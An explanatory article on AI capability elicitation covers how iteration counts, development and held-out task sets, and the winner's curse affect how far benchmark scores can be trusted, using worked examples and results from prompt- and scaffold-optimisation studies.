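# Iteration Counts, Development Sets and Held-Out Tasks in AI Capability Elicitation

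## Why does it matter how many configurations were tried?

In capability elicitation, evaluators try to bring out what a trained AI model can do. It is part of AI evaluation, in which people give a model tasks and score the results, often using a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. Companies, governments and outside testers use the scores to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack, or how it compares with a competitor's. A language model's score depends a good deal on how evaluators run it, so careful evaluators usually try a setup, look at what went wrong, change something and try again.

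The number of setups tried is a rough measure of effort. An evaluator who tried fifty probably came closer to the model's real ability than one who tried two. But trying more setups also makes it more likely that the best one did well by luck, or because it happens to suit the tasks in the test and few others, and the final score alone doesn't show whether this happened.

### What elicitation changes

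*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual elicitation techniques. Evaluators write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to split a task into parts. They give it tools such as a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They also embed the model in a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it. Many papers from 2026 call this a "harness". Fine-tuning, which is further training, also counts as elicitation, though much of the recent work on repeated revision doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers learned in training).

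A language model by itself only produces text. If the task is to repair a broken program, a scaffold gives the model the task, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, decides what to drop when the record grows too long, and ends the run.

A configuration is the full combination of prompt, scaffold and settings used to run a fixed model. The settings include temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. The computer running the test can also affect the result. Anthropic points out that when a test environment has no spare memory, a brief spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

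Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows how much prompts and sampling settings vary even on GPQA-Diamond, a simple benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions. One popular library runs the questions at temperature 0 and ends the prompt with an instruction to think step by step. A library from OpenAI uses temperature 0.5 and requires the answer in a fixed format on the last line. OpenAI's code for its open-weight models uses temperature 1.0 and omits the step-by-step instruction. Agent benchmarks, where the model acts over many steps, also require a scaffold, which is the tools and control code around the model. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently of the developers, considers the scaffold the most influential choice.

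One model can have many scores on one benchmark without any of them being wrong. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) treats each entry on a coding leaderboard as the product of a model and a scaffold together. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), which does not cover coding or agent tasks, recommends reporting a band of scores across configurations, because any single score is one draw from that band. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that readers take the same score as a fact about the model, a sign of the field's progress, and a fact about the agent, which is the model and scaffold together. Zhang and colleagues hold that only the last reading is well defined.

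### One elicitation loop, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model handles routine jobs on a computer's command line, and has 20 tasks to find out with. (The example is an invention, numbers included.)

With a plain prompt and a basic scaffold, the model solves 8 of the 20 tasks. The evaluator reads the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and what it got back, and finds that a bug in the scaffold cut off the end of the longer task descriptions. With the bug fixed, the model solves 11. In several of the remaining failures, the model submitted its answer without checking it and left most of its budget unused. The evaluator adds a display of the remaining budget and a reminder to check, and the score rises to 13. Both faults come from a list of easily fixable failures in the elicitation guidelines of METR (2024), an independent evaluator of AI models.

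Next the evaluator notices three failures in which the file the model needed was in a backup folder, a hiding place that the task writer apparently favored. The evaluator adds an instruction to the prompt to look in backup folders first, and the model now solves 16 tasks. The evaluator then rewords the prompt's opening sentence twice, and the model solves 15 tasks with one version and 17 with the other. The evaluator stops and reports the best score, 17 of 20, or 85%.

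The evaluator made five iterations, scoring each revision before choosing the next, and so compared six configurations, including the starting one. Suppose a colleague supplies 20 new tasks of the same general kind. The starting configuration again solves 8, and the winning one solves 13. Elicitation therefore brought a large improvement, from 40% to 65%, but the reported score overstated the improvement by 20 percentage points.

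That excess is score inflation. If S(c, D) stands for the average score of configuration c on a set of tasks D, and ĉ for the candidate with the highest S(c, D), then on a set H of new tasks

score inflation = S(ĉ, D) − S(ĉ, H).

The sources of the 20 points are easy to trace in such a small example. The bug repair and the reminder to check would help on almost any task, while the line about backup folders helps with one author's habits. The last rewording may have had no effect, because a model's output varies from run to run, and an evaluator who ran the same prompt twice could also have seen 15 and then 17. Picking the highest score favours candidates that are good, candidates that fit these 20 tasks, and candidates that had a lucky run, and an evaluator cannot distinguish them by the score alone.

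Until recently people did nearly all of this by hand. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the manual routine as inspecting transcripts, diagnosing failures and revising the scaffold, then turns to methods that automate it. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which one model attempts the tasks and a proposer, which may be a second and stronger model, reads the transcripts and scores and writes the next candidates. The program keeps every version and returns the one that scored highest on the tasks used in the search. The invented evaluator followed the same rule, but software can apply it to far more candidates than a person would have the patience for.

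### Stopping too early and tuning too long

If the evaluator had reported the first run, the published score would have been 40%, even though the model needed only a bug fix and a reminder to do much better. This error is called under-elicitation, and it means the reported score is lower than reasonable further work would produce. No fixed number of revisions rules it out. In its guidelines, METR instead asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and do not expect another team to beat their score by much.

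Whether elicitation falls short depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, notes in its *Best Practice* guide for outside evaluators that they do not always need the highest score a model can reach. Someone who wants to know how a customer-service model will perform for ordinary customers should elicit to that level. According to the guide, evaluators can get the answer wrong by missing abilities that the model has but does not show under default settings, or by overfitting.

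Overfitting means fitting a configuration to peculiarities of the tasks it was tuned on, so that its gains shrink or vanish on new tasks. The backup-folder line is a mild case. Ding and colleagues count a change as overfitting when it raises the score through a pattern specific to the benchmark or the tuning tasks, without making the agent better at the intended job. Crude forms include scaffolds with stored answers, lookup tables, or rules that fire when certain words appear in a task. Subtler forms rely on how the benchmark was built, for example a numerical cut-off that matches only the benchmark's statistics.

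The lucky last rewording scored well by chance, not because it was fitted to the tasks. Choosing the top scorer creates a bias that statisticians call the winner's curse, in which the highest-scoring candidate's measured score tends to be above its true level. The size of the bias depends on the number of candidates and tasks, among other things. It can arise even if nobody reads the transcripts.

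More iterations make under-elicitation less likely, but they also make an overstated score more likely if the evaluator tunes and reports on the same tasks. An iteration count therefore means little without knowing which tasks the evaluator used for tuning.

### Training, validation and test sets

Machine learning researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that the field "turns on one simple trick", splitting the data into one part for training and another for testing. The goal is to find out how a model will do on new examples. The University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, define the generalisation error as the expected loss, or penalty for mistakes, on a random future example. Nobody can measure this error directly, but the average loss on a random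 sample of examples estimates it, provided those examples were not used to build the model.

Researchers usually split their data into three sets. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to fit the training set. Researchers then compare several trained models on the validation set and pick the best. Picking the best is itself a way of fitting to the validation set, so the chosen model's score there is somewhat too high. Researchers therefore report its score on a test set, which they keep for the end.

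Elicitation without fine-tuning can still overfit, even though no weights change. In the invented example, information about the tasks entered the configuration through a person who read the failures and wrote a line of prompt. A smaller amount can enter even when an evaluator sees only total scores and keeps the highest-scoring candidate, because the choice then depends on those tasks. A short prompt has much less room for memorised detail than billions of weights do, but a scaffold is a program and can hold a table of answers. Wang and colleagues therefore hold that a search violates the usual separation of training and test data if it uses a benchmark's own test cases as feedback and then reports its final score on that benchmark.

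The sets do not have standard names yet. *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026), *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) and *HarnessCompass* (2026) all present methods for revising scaffolds automatically, but each uses a different term for the tasks its method learns from.

| Source | Tasks that guide revisions | Tasks for the reported score |
|---|---|---|
| METR | dev set | test set |
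| International Network | exploratory set and tuning set | evaluation set |
| Ding and colleagues | search set | held-out set |
| *Object-Oriented Harness* | discovery tasks | held-out tasks |
| *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses* | training set | held-out set |
| *HarnessCompass* | evolution set | held-out set |

From here on, the development set means all the tasks whose results may guide revisions. The validation set is the part of it that an evaluator reserves for choosing among finished candidates. Some methods don't use one. *MemoHarness* (2026) uses validation to choose the scaffold it reports, even though this will sometimes miss the version that scored highest during the search. The reported score comes from the held-out set, which contains tasks that played no part in revising or choosing the configuration.

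A task is held out only if it played no part in elicitation. In a study of improvements made to models after training, METR (2024) called its tasks fully held out because none of its agent development or training had used them. If an evaluator checks results on a set of tasks halfway through and then acts on them, that set has become development data, whatever its label. Tasks held back from elicitation may still have appeared in the model's original training, a separate problem that evaluators call contamination.

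### What depends on the score

The most serious use of these scores is in decisions about risk. AI developers' safety plans commonly name abilities that would call for extra precautions or a halt if a model showed them. Under-elicitation can lead testers to conclude wrongly that a model lacks these abilities. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a red team, a group of testers who play the part of a user trying to scaffold a model for a dangerous task. Their result is meant to be an upper bound on what a real attacker could achieve. If the team gives up after two prompts, that bound will be too low. METR adds that a model's weights may leak or be public, leaving outsiders free to modify it, and that a great many people will try different approaches on a widely used model.

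Overfitting can make a percentage score misleading, even though each task the model completed is still evidence of what it can do. If the model carried out a dangerous task, it can carry out that task, however many prompts were tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes the related point that demonstrated capabilities form a lower bound on what a system can do. But a score of 60% on a standard set does not predict a similar score on other questions from that set if someone chose the configuration because it did well on the questions in the sample. And if the scaffold contained the answers, the run demonstrated little about the model. An evaluator who overlooks this may impose burdensome restrictions on a model that did not call for them.

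Comparisons between models suffer from both errors at once. If a developer tries forty configurations on its own model and one on an equally able rival, its own model's score is inflated, the rival is under-elicited, and the gap between their scores reflects the developer's effort. One remedy is to give both models the same prompt, but the International Network warns that a prompt poorly suited to a model reveals little about what that model could do. Epoch AI sees a risk in tailoring the scaffold to each model, because this encourages hill-climbing, the pursuit of a higher benchmark score for its own sake. It suggests using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading commercial agent products to find out what the best systems can do. Zhang and colleagues accept either one specified scaffold for every model or a grid that tests each model with several.

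Claims that a new scaffold beats an old one are the most vulnerable to score inflation. The new scaffold has usually been through many rounds of selection on the benchmark, while the baseline is whatever the team started with. Almost all of the inflation is therefore in the new scaffold's score, where it looks like progress. The new scaffold may also just use more computation on each task, for example by sampling five answers and taking a majority vote, which the old scaffold could have done too. Zhang and colleagues point out that people already use scores like these to decide which models to fund and which agents to deploy.

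## What counts as one iteration, and how well does the count measure effort?

In the 20-task example, the evaluator made five iterations and had six configurations to choose from. The iteration and configuration counts stay that close only when one person revises one configuration at a time and scores every version. Software can write several versions in a round, drop most of them after a quick check and score the rest in full. Manual edits are harder to count, because a prompt edit can take seconds and a developer who keeps no log won't know afterwards how many there were. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners who build applications on language models, and one of them had spent two months adjusting prompts before settling for the accuracy reached.

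### Units that give different totals

For a person working by hand, an iteration is one scored revision. For an optimiser, a program that revises configurations automatically, it is one round, which may contain several candidates. Asking a model to improve its own answer does not count as an iteration. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran 12-turn conversations in which a model repeatedly received its previous answer and an instruction to improve it. The procedure stayed the same while the answer changed, so the whole conversation belongs to one configuration.

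*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) shows how much the numbers of iterations, prompts written and prompts fully scored can differ. It compares nine ways of revising prompts automatically, using one small language model both to do the tasks and to rewrite the prompts. In each iteration, the program ran an existing prompt on 20 tasks and had the model write five new versions. In most variants, it then tried each version on three tasks. If any beat the parent prompt, it scored at most one of them on a full set of about 100 to 150 tasks. A search of 20 iterations therefore wrote up to 100 prompts and fully scored at most 20 of them.

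*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used an optimiser called GEPA to improve the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations. One search took 240 task runs and produced seven candidates, including the starting one. The winner was three revisions from the start. In a run from *SPLICE* (2026), the winning prompt was candidate 53 but only six revisions from the start, because most of the other candidates were on other branches.

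A larger invented project shows how this affects a report. The evaluator has 40 tuning tasks, 20 validation tasks and 100 held-out tasks. After running the starting configuration on the tuning tasks, the evaluator makes 12 revisions by hand, reading transcripts each time, and tests eight of them on five tasks and the other four on all 40. The evaluator then runs the best version on the held-out set to check progress, finds the total disappointing and starts an optimiser, which receives total scores but no transcripts. The optimiser produces 10 rounds of four candidates, three of which crash on loading. It tests the other 37 on 10 tasks each, then runs the six most promising on all 40 tuning tasks. Finally, the evaluator compares five finalists on the validation tasks and runs the winner on the held-out set.

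| Stage | Revisions or rounds | Candidates written | New candidates scored | Full passes over the tuning tasks | Task runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting configuration | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Revision by hand | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 200 |
| Optimiser | 10 | 40 | 37 | 6 | 610 |
| Comparing finalists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Held-out runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 22 | 53 | 50 | 11 | 1,150 |

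The evaluator also looked at held-out results twice. They could truthfully say they tried 11, 22, 50 or 53 things, and the relevant count for computing costs would be 1,150.

These units are useful for different purposes. The number of rounds shows how often the reviser could learn from results. The number of candidates written includes dead ends, which took work but could never be selected. The number of candidates scored is the best single measure of how many chances there were to get lucky, though a score on five tasks is much noisier than a score on 40. The search that Ding and colleagues describe picks its winner from the candidates of all rounds together, so ten rounds of four candidates give 40 chances, and reporting "10 iterations" understates that number fourfold.

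The number of rounds is an especially poor measure of how much evidence went into a search. *Scale and Selection* (2026), a study of scaffolds for robot agents, held the number of rounds fixed and varied the runs per scaffold from 5 to 100. Each round tested both the current best scaffold and a challenger, so one round could take from 10 to 200 task runs.

### What a single total hides

If an evaluator writes 50 prompts before running any of them, the tuning tasks only determine which of the 50 is chosen, which is less than six bits of information. If the evaluator instead writes each prompt after reading the failures of the previous one, the fiftieth may contain hints for dozens of tasks. The result also depends more on who did the work. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card and colleagues, 2019) calls manual search the least reproducible kind of adaptive search, because different practitioners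 make different decisions.

The information available to the reviser also matters. In Zhou and Cheng's experiments, 20 iterations of revision based on failed tasks raised held-out accuracy by an average of 8.0 percentage points across five datasets, while 20 iterations without seeing any examples raised it by 1.4. Most of the difference came from one mathematics dataset, and the two variants also screened their candidates differently, so the difference can't be attributed to the examples alone.

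Lumer and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback better. Their optimiser normally received comments identifying each fault in a citation, such as a dead link or a page that did not support the claim. When they replaced the comments with a single number, the average score on held-out tasks fell by 0.021 instead of rising by 0.075, on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran only two searches per condition, so the result suggests the direction of the effect but does not establish its size.

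Detailed feedback also lets the reviser copy training questions and answers into the prompt, which a reviser who sees only total scores cannot do. In the main experiment by Lumer and colleagues, nearly half the words in the winning prompt were training questions with their answers. The copied answers brought no measurable benefit, even on the questions they came from.

A total also omits a third fact, which is the tasks each run used. The small table below, a proposal and not a published standard, records these facts separately. It has one row per task set and groups the configurations scored on that set by what the person or program choosing them already knew about it.

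| Task set | Chosen before any results from the set | Chosen after total scores only | Chosen after task-by-task results | Task runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tuning tasks | 1 | 37 | 12 | 850 |
| 20 validation tasks | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 held-out tasks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 200 |

The evaluator resumed work because of the first held-out score, so the final score does not come from an untouched set. The bottom row of the table shows this, but the figure "50 candidates" does not. The table still needs a note that the optimiser started from a hand-written configuration, so its 37 candidates inherited whatever the evaluator had learned from the transcripts.

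### The expected best of several tries

Dodge and colleagues calculated how the best score should grow with the number of configurations tried. They studied training settings, such as how fast a model learns, but the calculation applies to any configurations with scores.

Treat each configuration as an independent draw from the same pool, and let V be the score of one draw. The best of n draws is at most v only if every one of them is at most v. Because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

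P(best ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ.

The chance that the best is exactly v is the chance that it is at most v, minus the chance that it is below v. Multiplying by v and adding up over all possible scores gives the expected best:

E[best of n] = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ].

The true distribution of V is unknown, so Dodge and colleagues use the distribution of observed scores instead. Suppose five configurations scored 50, 52, 55, 58 and 65. The chance that two draws both fall below 65 is (4/5)², or 16/25, so the chance that the best is 65 is 9/25. The same method gives 7/25 for 58, 5/25 for 55, 3/25 for 52 and 1/25 for 50. Weighting each score by its chance gives an expected best score of 58.9, compared with 56.0 for a single draw.

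*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is too low on average, because it allows the same configuration to be drawn twice, which wastes a draw. The paper's correction averages the best score over every group of n different configurations. Five configurations form ten pairs. The score of 65 is the best in four of them, 58 in three, 55 in two and 52 in one, so the expected best of two is 59.6.

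| Configurations tried | Expected best, original estimate | Expected best, corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 58.9 | 59.6 |
| 3 | 60.6 | 61.9 |
| 4 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| 5 | 62.4 | 65.0 |

Each further try adds less than the one before. Neither estimate can exceed the highest score observed, so five tries are not enough to forecast the best of 50. The formula also does not distinguish better configurations from ones that scored higher by luck.

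Curves like this can show that which model scores higher depends on the tuning budget. When Dodge and colleagues tuned two text classifiers, the simpler one had higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 random tries, but the other, a neural network, did better with more. They also used the curves to estimate how many tries it took to reach published scores. In one published comparison of four models, matching the reported score took about two random tries for the simplest model and 20 for the model that the original paper was promoting. Only 10% of the 50 conference papers they sampled reported the number of tries.

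Elicitation seldom satisfies the assumption of independent draws. If a reviser learns from failures, later configurations tend to be better, and the best score climbs faster than the early scores would predict. On the other hand, twenty light edits of one prompt are nearly the same prompt, and the best of them may be little better than the best of three or four really different ones. (Each still gets a fresh chance at a lucky run, so the winner's curse does not shrink to the same extent.)

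Automatic searches seem to make smaller edits as they go on. In a 100-step search from *TextResNet* (2026), the edit distance between successive snapshots of the prompt fell from 0.416 over the first 25 steps to 0.049 over the last 25 (0 means identical text). The optimiser in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) rewrote an average of 4.3 of a prompt's five sections in its first round and 1.3 in later rounds.

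The sound way to get a curve for an adaptive search is to repeat the whole search several times and average the best score so far at each iteration. This is expensive, and researchers often skip it. Lumer and colleagues repeated their search three times, changing only the random seed, and the gain on the validation tasks ranged from 0.147 to 0.290.

### When searches find their best configuration

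Zhou and Cheng ran 45 searches, one for each combination of nine variants and five datasets. They recorded the iteration at which each search found its final prompt, meaning the prompt with the highest score on the full set used for selection. Nine searches ended with the prompt they had started from. The other 36 found their final prompt between iterations 1 and 19 of 20.

Excluding two variants that controlled how much subject knowledge a prompt could contain, 27 searches ended with a prompt other than the starting one. Ten of them found the final prompt in the first five iterations, and 12 found it after the tenth. Late finds would be expected even if all the candidates were equally good and only luck separated their scores, because the winner would then be about as likely to turn up late as early. Showing that long searches keep finding better prompts would therefore also require held-out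 scores taken during the search.

Zhou and Cheng also report that the variant that learned from failures needed about three iterations for each improvement on the prompt it was revising, but about ten for each improvement on the best prompt so far. Optimisers can often improve a mediocre prompt without producing a new best one.

Revising a decent prompt once more usually improves results only slightly. In *RLPE* (2026), models revised their own prompts, and almost every gain was under 3 points. The exception was a 9-point gain on a planning benchmark where the starting prompts were weak. Scaffolds also gain more when there is more room to improve. Over ten rounds in *MemoHarness*, the success rate on financial analysis rose from 42.5% to a peak of 65.0% around the eighth and ninth rounds, while on coding problems it stayed between 91% and 95%.

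In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models the same basic scaffold to improve, with a limit of 20 iterations, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. They report that models often found a good structure early and then made harmful changes. The final score came from the last revision rather than the best one, so it reflected any late damage. Yet when the researchers gave two of the models limits of 10, 15 and 20 iterations, held-out scores rose with each increase.

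Both findings can be true if a longer search also leaves more time to undo mistakes. But the evidence that more iterations help is weak, because the limits on steps and hours rose with the limit on iterations, and Huang and colleagues ran each search only once. One of the two models, Qwen3.7-Max, had stopped after 15 iterations in the main experiment anyway, so a higher limit does not always lead to more revisions.

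Small rises along these curves are weak evidence of improvement. Lumer and colleagues compared candidates on 24 validation tasks, so going from zero to full marks on one task raises the average by about four points. *HarnessX* (2026), whose search proposes four candidates per round, treats changes of up to 5% in a single round as noise.

### The case for and against counting

The count has two advantages. It is easy to record, since an optimiser's log already contains it and a person can keep a running list. It is also directly relevant to selection bias (the winner's curse), which grows when an evaluator scores another candidate, even one written in a second, but not when the evaluator spends a week thinking between runs. The number of candidates scored is therefore a better guide to this bias than hours or money, although the size of the bias also depends on how noisy the scores are and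 how much the candidates differ.

The count is a much weaker measure of effort. One revision by someone who knows the model well may achieve as much as dozens of blind rewordings. Lumer and colleagues tested a prompt that kept only the general rules from their winning prompt, without the copied answers, to see how a practitioner who simply wrote those rules down would have done. This version recovered about 57% of the improvement on 100 held-out tasks. The estimate is rough, since the interval around the recovered gain includes zero, and the rules themselves came from the search. But anyone who now starts from those rules gets a large part of the search's benefit and can report zero iterations. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with training settings, where researchers often can't measure how much past experience went into choosing the range of values to try.

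Automation has further weakened the link between iteration count and effort, because a machine can run its twentieth iteration as easily as its first. *Evo-Bench* set a limit of 20 iterations, but the model making the revisions cost anywhere from less than a dollar to more than $500 per search. Of the nine models, only GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.7 Code used all 20 iterations. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with a held-out score of 46.3, while Kimi K2.7 Code came eighth with 38.7, behind Qwen3.7-Max, which reached 41.5 in 15 iterations. A budget can also be used for repeated sampling instead of revision. When Wang and colleagues gave each method five attempts per task, repeated sampling with one fixed scaffold did better than revising the scaffold.

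A high iteration count may mean only that the reviser kept failing to improve the prompt. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, Zhou and Cheng started from an empty prompt, apart from a fixed instruction about using the supplied text and formatting the answer. Six of their nine variants ran for 20 iterations without finding a prompt that scored better on the selection tasks. An evaluator who saw only those six could easily have concluded that the model had reached its limit at about 38% accuracy. A seventh variant, which alternated between revising with examples and revising without them, also ran for 20 iterations and reached 45% on held-out questions.

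## How much can picking the best of many configurations inflate a score?

Suppose ten configurations are equally good, and each would solve 40% of an endless supply of similar tasks. If an evaluator runs all ten on 50 tasks, their scores will vary by chance. If that variation is independent across configurations, the best score will average about 51%. Reporting the best score would therefore overstate the true success rate by almost 11 points on average, even if the evaluator fitted nothing to the tasks.

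The inflation that comes from picking the best of many configurations is called the winner's curse, and it isn't specific to AI. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) points out that researchers have the same problem when they choose between versions of a questionnaire.

### The best of N equal configurations

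Let p be the true accuracy of each configuration, n the number of tasks and N the number of configurations. A configuration scores 1 on a task with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of p(1−p) per task. The average over n tasks then has a standard deviation of

σ = √(p(1−p)/n).

For p = 0.4 and n = 50, σ is 6.9 percentage points.

The configurations usually run on the same tasks, so part of their luck is shared. If the sample happens to contain many easy tasks, every score goes up. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. If the errors are roughly normal, the score of configuration i is

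p + σ√ρ · C + σ√(1−ρ) · Zᵢ,

where C is the shared luck, Zᵢ is the configuration's own luck, and all of these are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. C is the same for everyone and can't affect who wins. The winner is simply the configuration with the largest Zᵢ. Since C averages zero, the best score exceeds p by an average of

σ√(1−ρ) · κ_N,

where κ_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. (The common shortcut √(2 ln N) is too high at these sizes, and gives 3.03 for 100.)

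The table shows this inflation in percentage points for p = 0.4.

| Configurations | 50 tasks, ρ = 0 | 50 tasks, ρ = 0.5 | 500 tasks, ρ = 0 | 500 tasks, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 17.4 | 12.3 | 5.5 | 3.9 |

Going from 10 configurations to 100 raises the inflation by 63%, and going from 50 tasks to 500 divides it by 3.2. A correlation of 0.5 between the configurations' scores removes 29% of the inflation. At a correlation of 1, all the configurations would get the same score, so picking the best would not inflate it.

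The log of such a search can look like steady progress. An evaluator might test 99 revisions, each exactly as good as the starting configuration, and keep any that beats the best score so far. Ignoring ties, the first revision has a 1/2 chance of setting a record, the second 1/3, and the last 1/100. Adding up the chances for all 99 gives about 4.2 apparent improvements on average. Only scores on tasks that played no part in selection would show that these improvements weren't real. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that 60% of 90 studies of self-improving AI systems reported such scores.

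### How well the formula fits real configurations

*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) measured the effect with eight configurations of one 7-billion-parameter model. The configurations combined two temperatures, prompts with and without five worked examples, and answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers scored all eight on 4,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and treated those scores as the true ones. They then drew 20,000 small samples of questions and picked the highest-scoring configuration on each.

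When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winning score was 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When the researchers split the budget and gave each configuration eight questions of its own, the gap was 18.9 points. The winner was not always the best configuration, so its score exceeded its own true accuracy by slightly more, about 3.5 and 21.4 points. Eight times as many questions per configuration would by itself cut the noise by a factor of 2.8. Much of the remaining difference comes from luck in which questions are drawn, which cancels out when all configurations answer the same ones. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore run every candidate on the same tasks.

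In these two cases, a normal model with matching correlations predicted 3.05 and 19.02 points, very close to the actual values. The model overestimates the excess when scores are near the top of the scale and there are few tasks. For three groups of simple classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate, it predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points with eight examples each, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4. A score can't exceed 100%, so luck can't add much to one that is already close to that limit.

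Viakhirev and colleagues also proved upper limits that do not assume normal errors. If V is the sum of the variances of the N scores and no two errors are negatively correlated, the average inflation cannot exceed ((N−1)/N)·√V. If the errors are independent, the limit falls to √((N−1)/(2N))·√V. For ten configurations on 50 tasks at p = 0.4, the limits are 19.7 and 14.7 points, well above the 10.7 in the table. In the MMLU-Pro example with shared questions, the limit was 14.9 points.

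### When some candidates really are better

Real candidates differ in quality, so the highest score partly reflects a better candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) models a loop that generates several revisions of the current configuration, scores them, and keeps the best if it outscores the current one.

Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and e the standard deviation of each candidate's own measurement error. The best-scoring candidate will then lead the average candidate by a measured margin of √(s²+e²)·κ_N. Only part of that lead is real. The real part is the signal share,

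h = s²/(s²+e²),

and the rest, (1−h)·√(s²+e²)·κ_N, is the winner's curse. If the candidates don't differ at all, s and h are zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one, with e equal to σ√(1−ρ).

If four candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points and each is measured with an error of 6 points, the signal share is 9/45, or 20%. The winner appears to lead the average candidate by 6.9 points, but its real lead is 1.4 points. With four times as many tasks, the error halves to 3 points and the signal share rises to 50%. The winner's apparent lead falls to 4.4 points, but it is a better choice because its real lead rises to 2.2 points. The winner's score tends to drop when it is remeasured, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

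Keeping only revisions that score higher adds further bias. Suppose a revision is truly 6 points worse than the current configuration, and the comparison has a standard error of 6 points. The revision will still score higher about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain overstates its true effect by about 9 points on average, because it scores higher only when the error favors it by more than 6 points. A loop whose revisions are mostly harmful can therefore produce a string of measured gains while its real performance declines.

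All candidates also share an error, because each is compared with the same current configuration. If that configuration's score was lucky, every challenger looks worse by comparison than it is. This error averages zero when each round uses new tasks. But if the loop keeps reusing one set, the current configuration was selected partly because it was lucky on that set, and challengers without the same luck have to overcome its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and it may block good revisions as well as harmful ones.

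### What happened when models rewrote their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the model on three tasks, using Qwen language models that wrote their own instructions. The tasks were classifying questions into 50 categories (TREC), classifying bank customers' requests into 77 categories (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, or generation, the language model received the current instruction and four failures, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a selection set and normally kept the best if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang kept 600 other items per task to measure the true scores.

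In some exploratory runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the 600 held-out items, not just the winners. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. With 16 selection items, the winner's real lead over its round was 1% to 51% of its measured lead. The selection model predicted these shares with an average error of 6 percentage points, or 3 when Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution of true effects with the observed one.

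They then ran a preregistered study, writing down the hypotheses and design before the first run, though they wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the start, when 16 of 336 runs had finished. The study used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all three tasks and a 7-billion-parameter model on TREC, with eight repetitions per condition. The failures shown to the rewriting model came from a separate pool, so it never saw the selection items. Any inflation therefore came from choosing between candidates, not from writing prompts to fit those items.

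When 16 items were used to select the instruction, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on the held-out set. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The results for the five hypotheses were mixed.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Loops gain more held-out accuracy with 256 selection items than with 16 | Supported on TREC, by 10.5 ± 2.6 points for the small model and 6.4 ± 0.7 for the larger. Not supported on GSM8K (1.6 ± 2.2) |
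| Score inflation is smaller with 256 items | Supported in three settings, by about 15 points. On Banking77 the reduction was 10.5 points (p = 0.058) |
| With 16 items, the loop makes Banking77 accuracy worse | Not supported. Accuracy changed by −0.6 ± 0.7 points |
| A rule calibrated on pilot runs beats keeping every apparent improvement | Not supported. It ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points lower |
| Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half beats keeping every apparent improvement | Not supported. It ended 1.6 ± 1.2 points lower |

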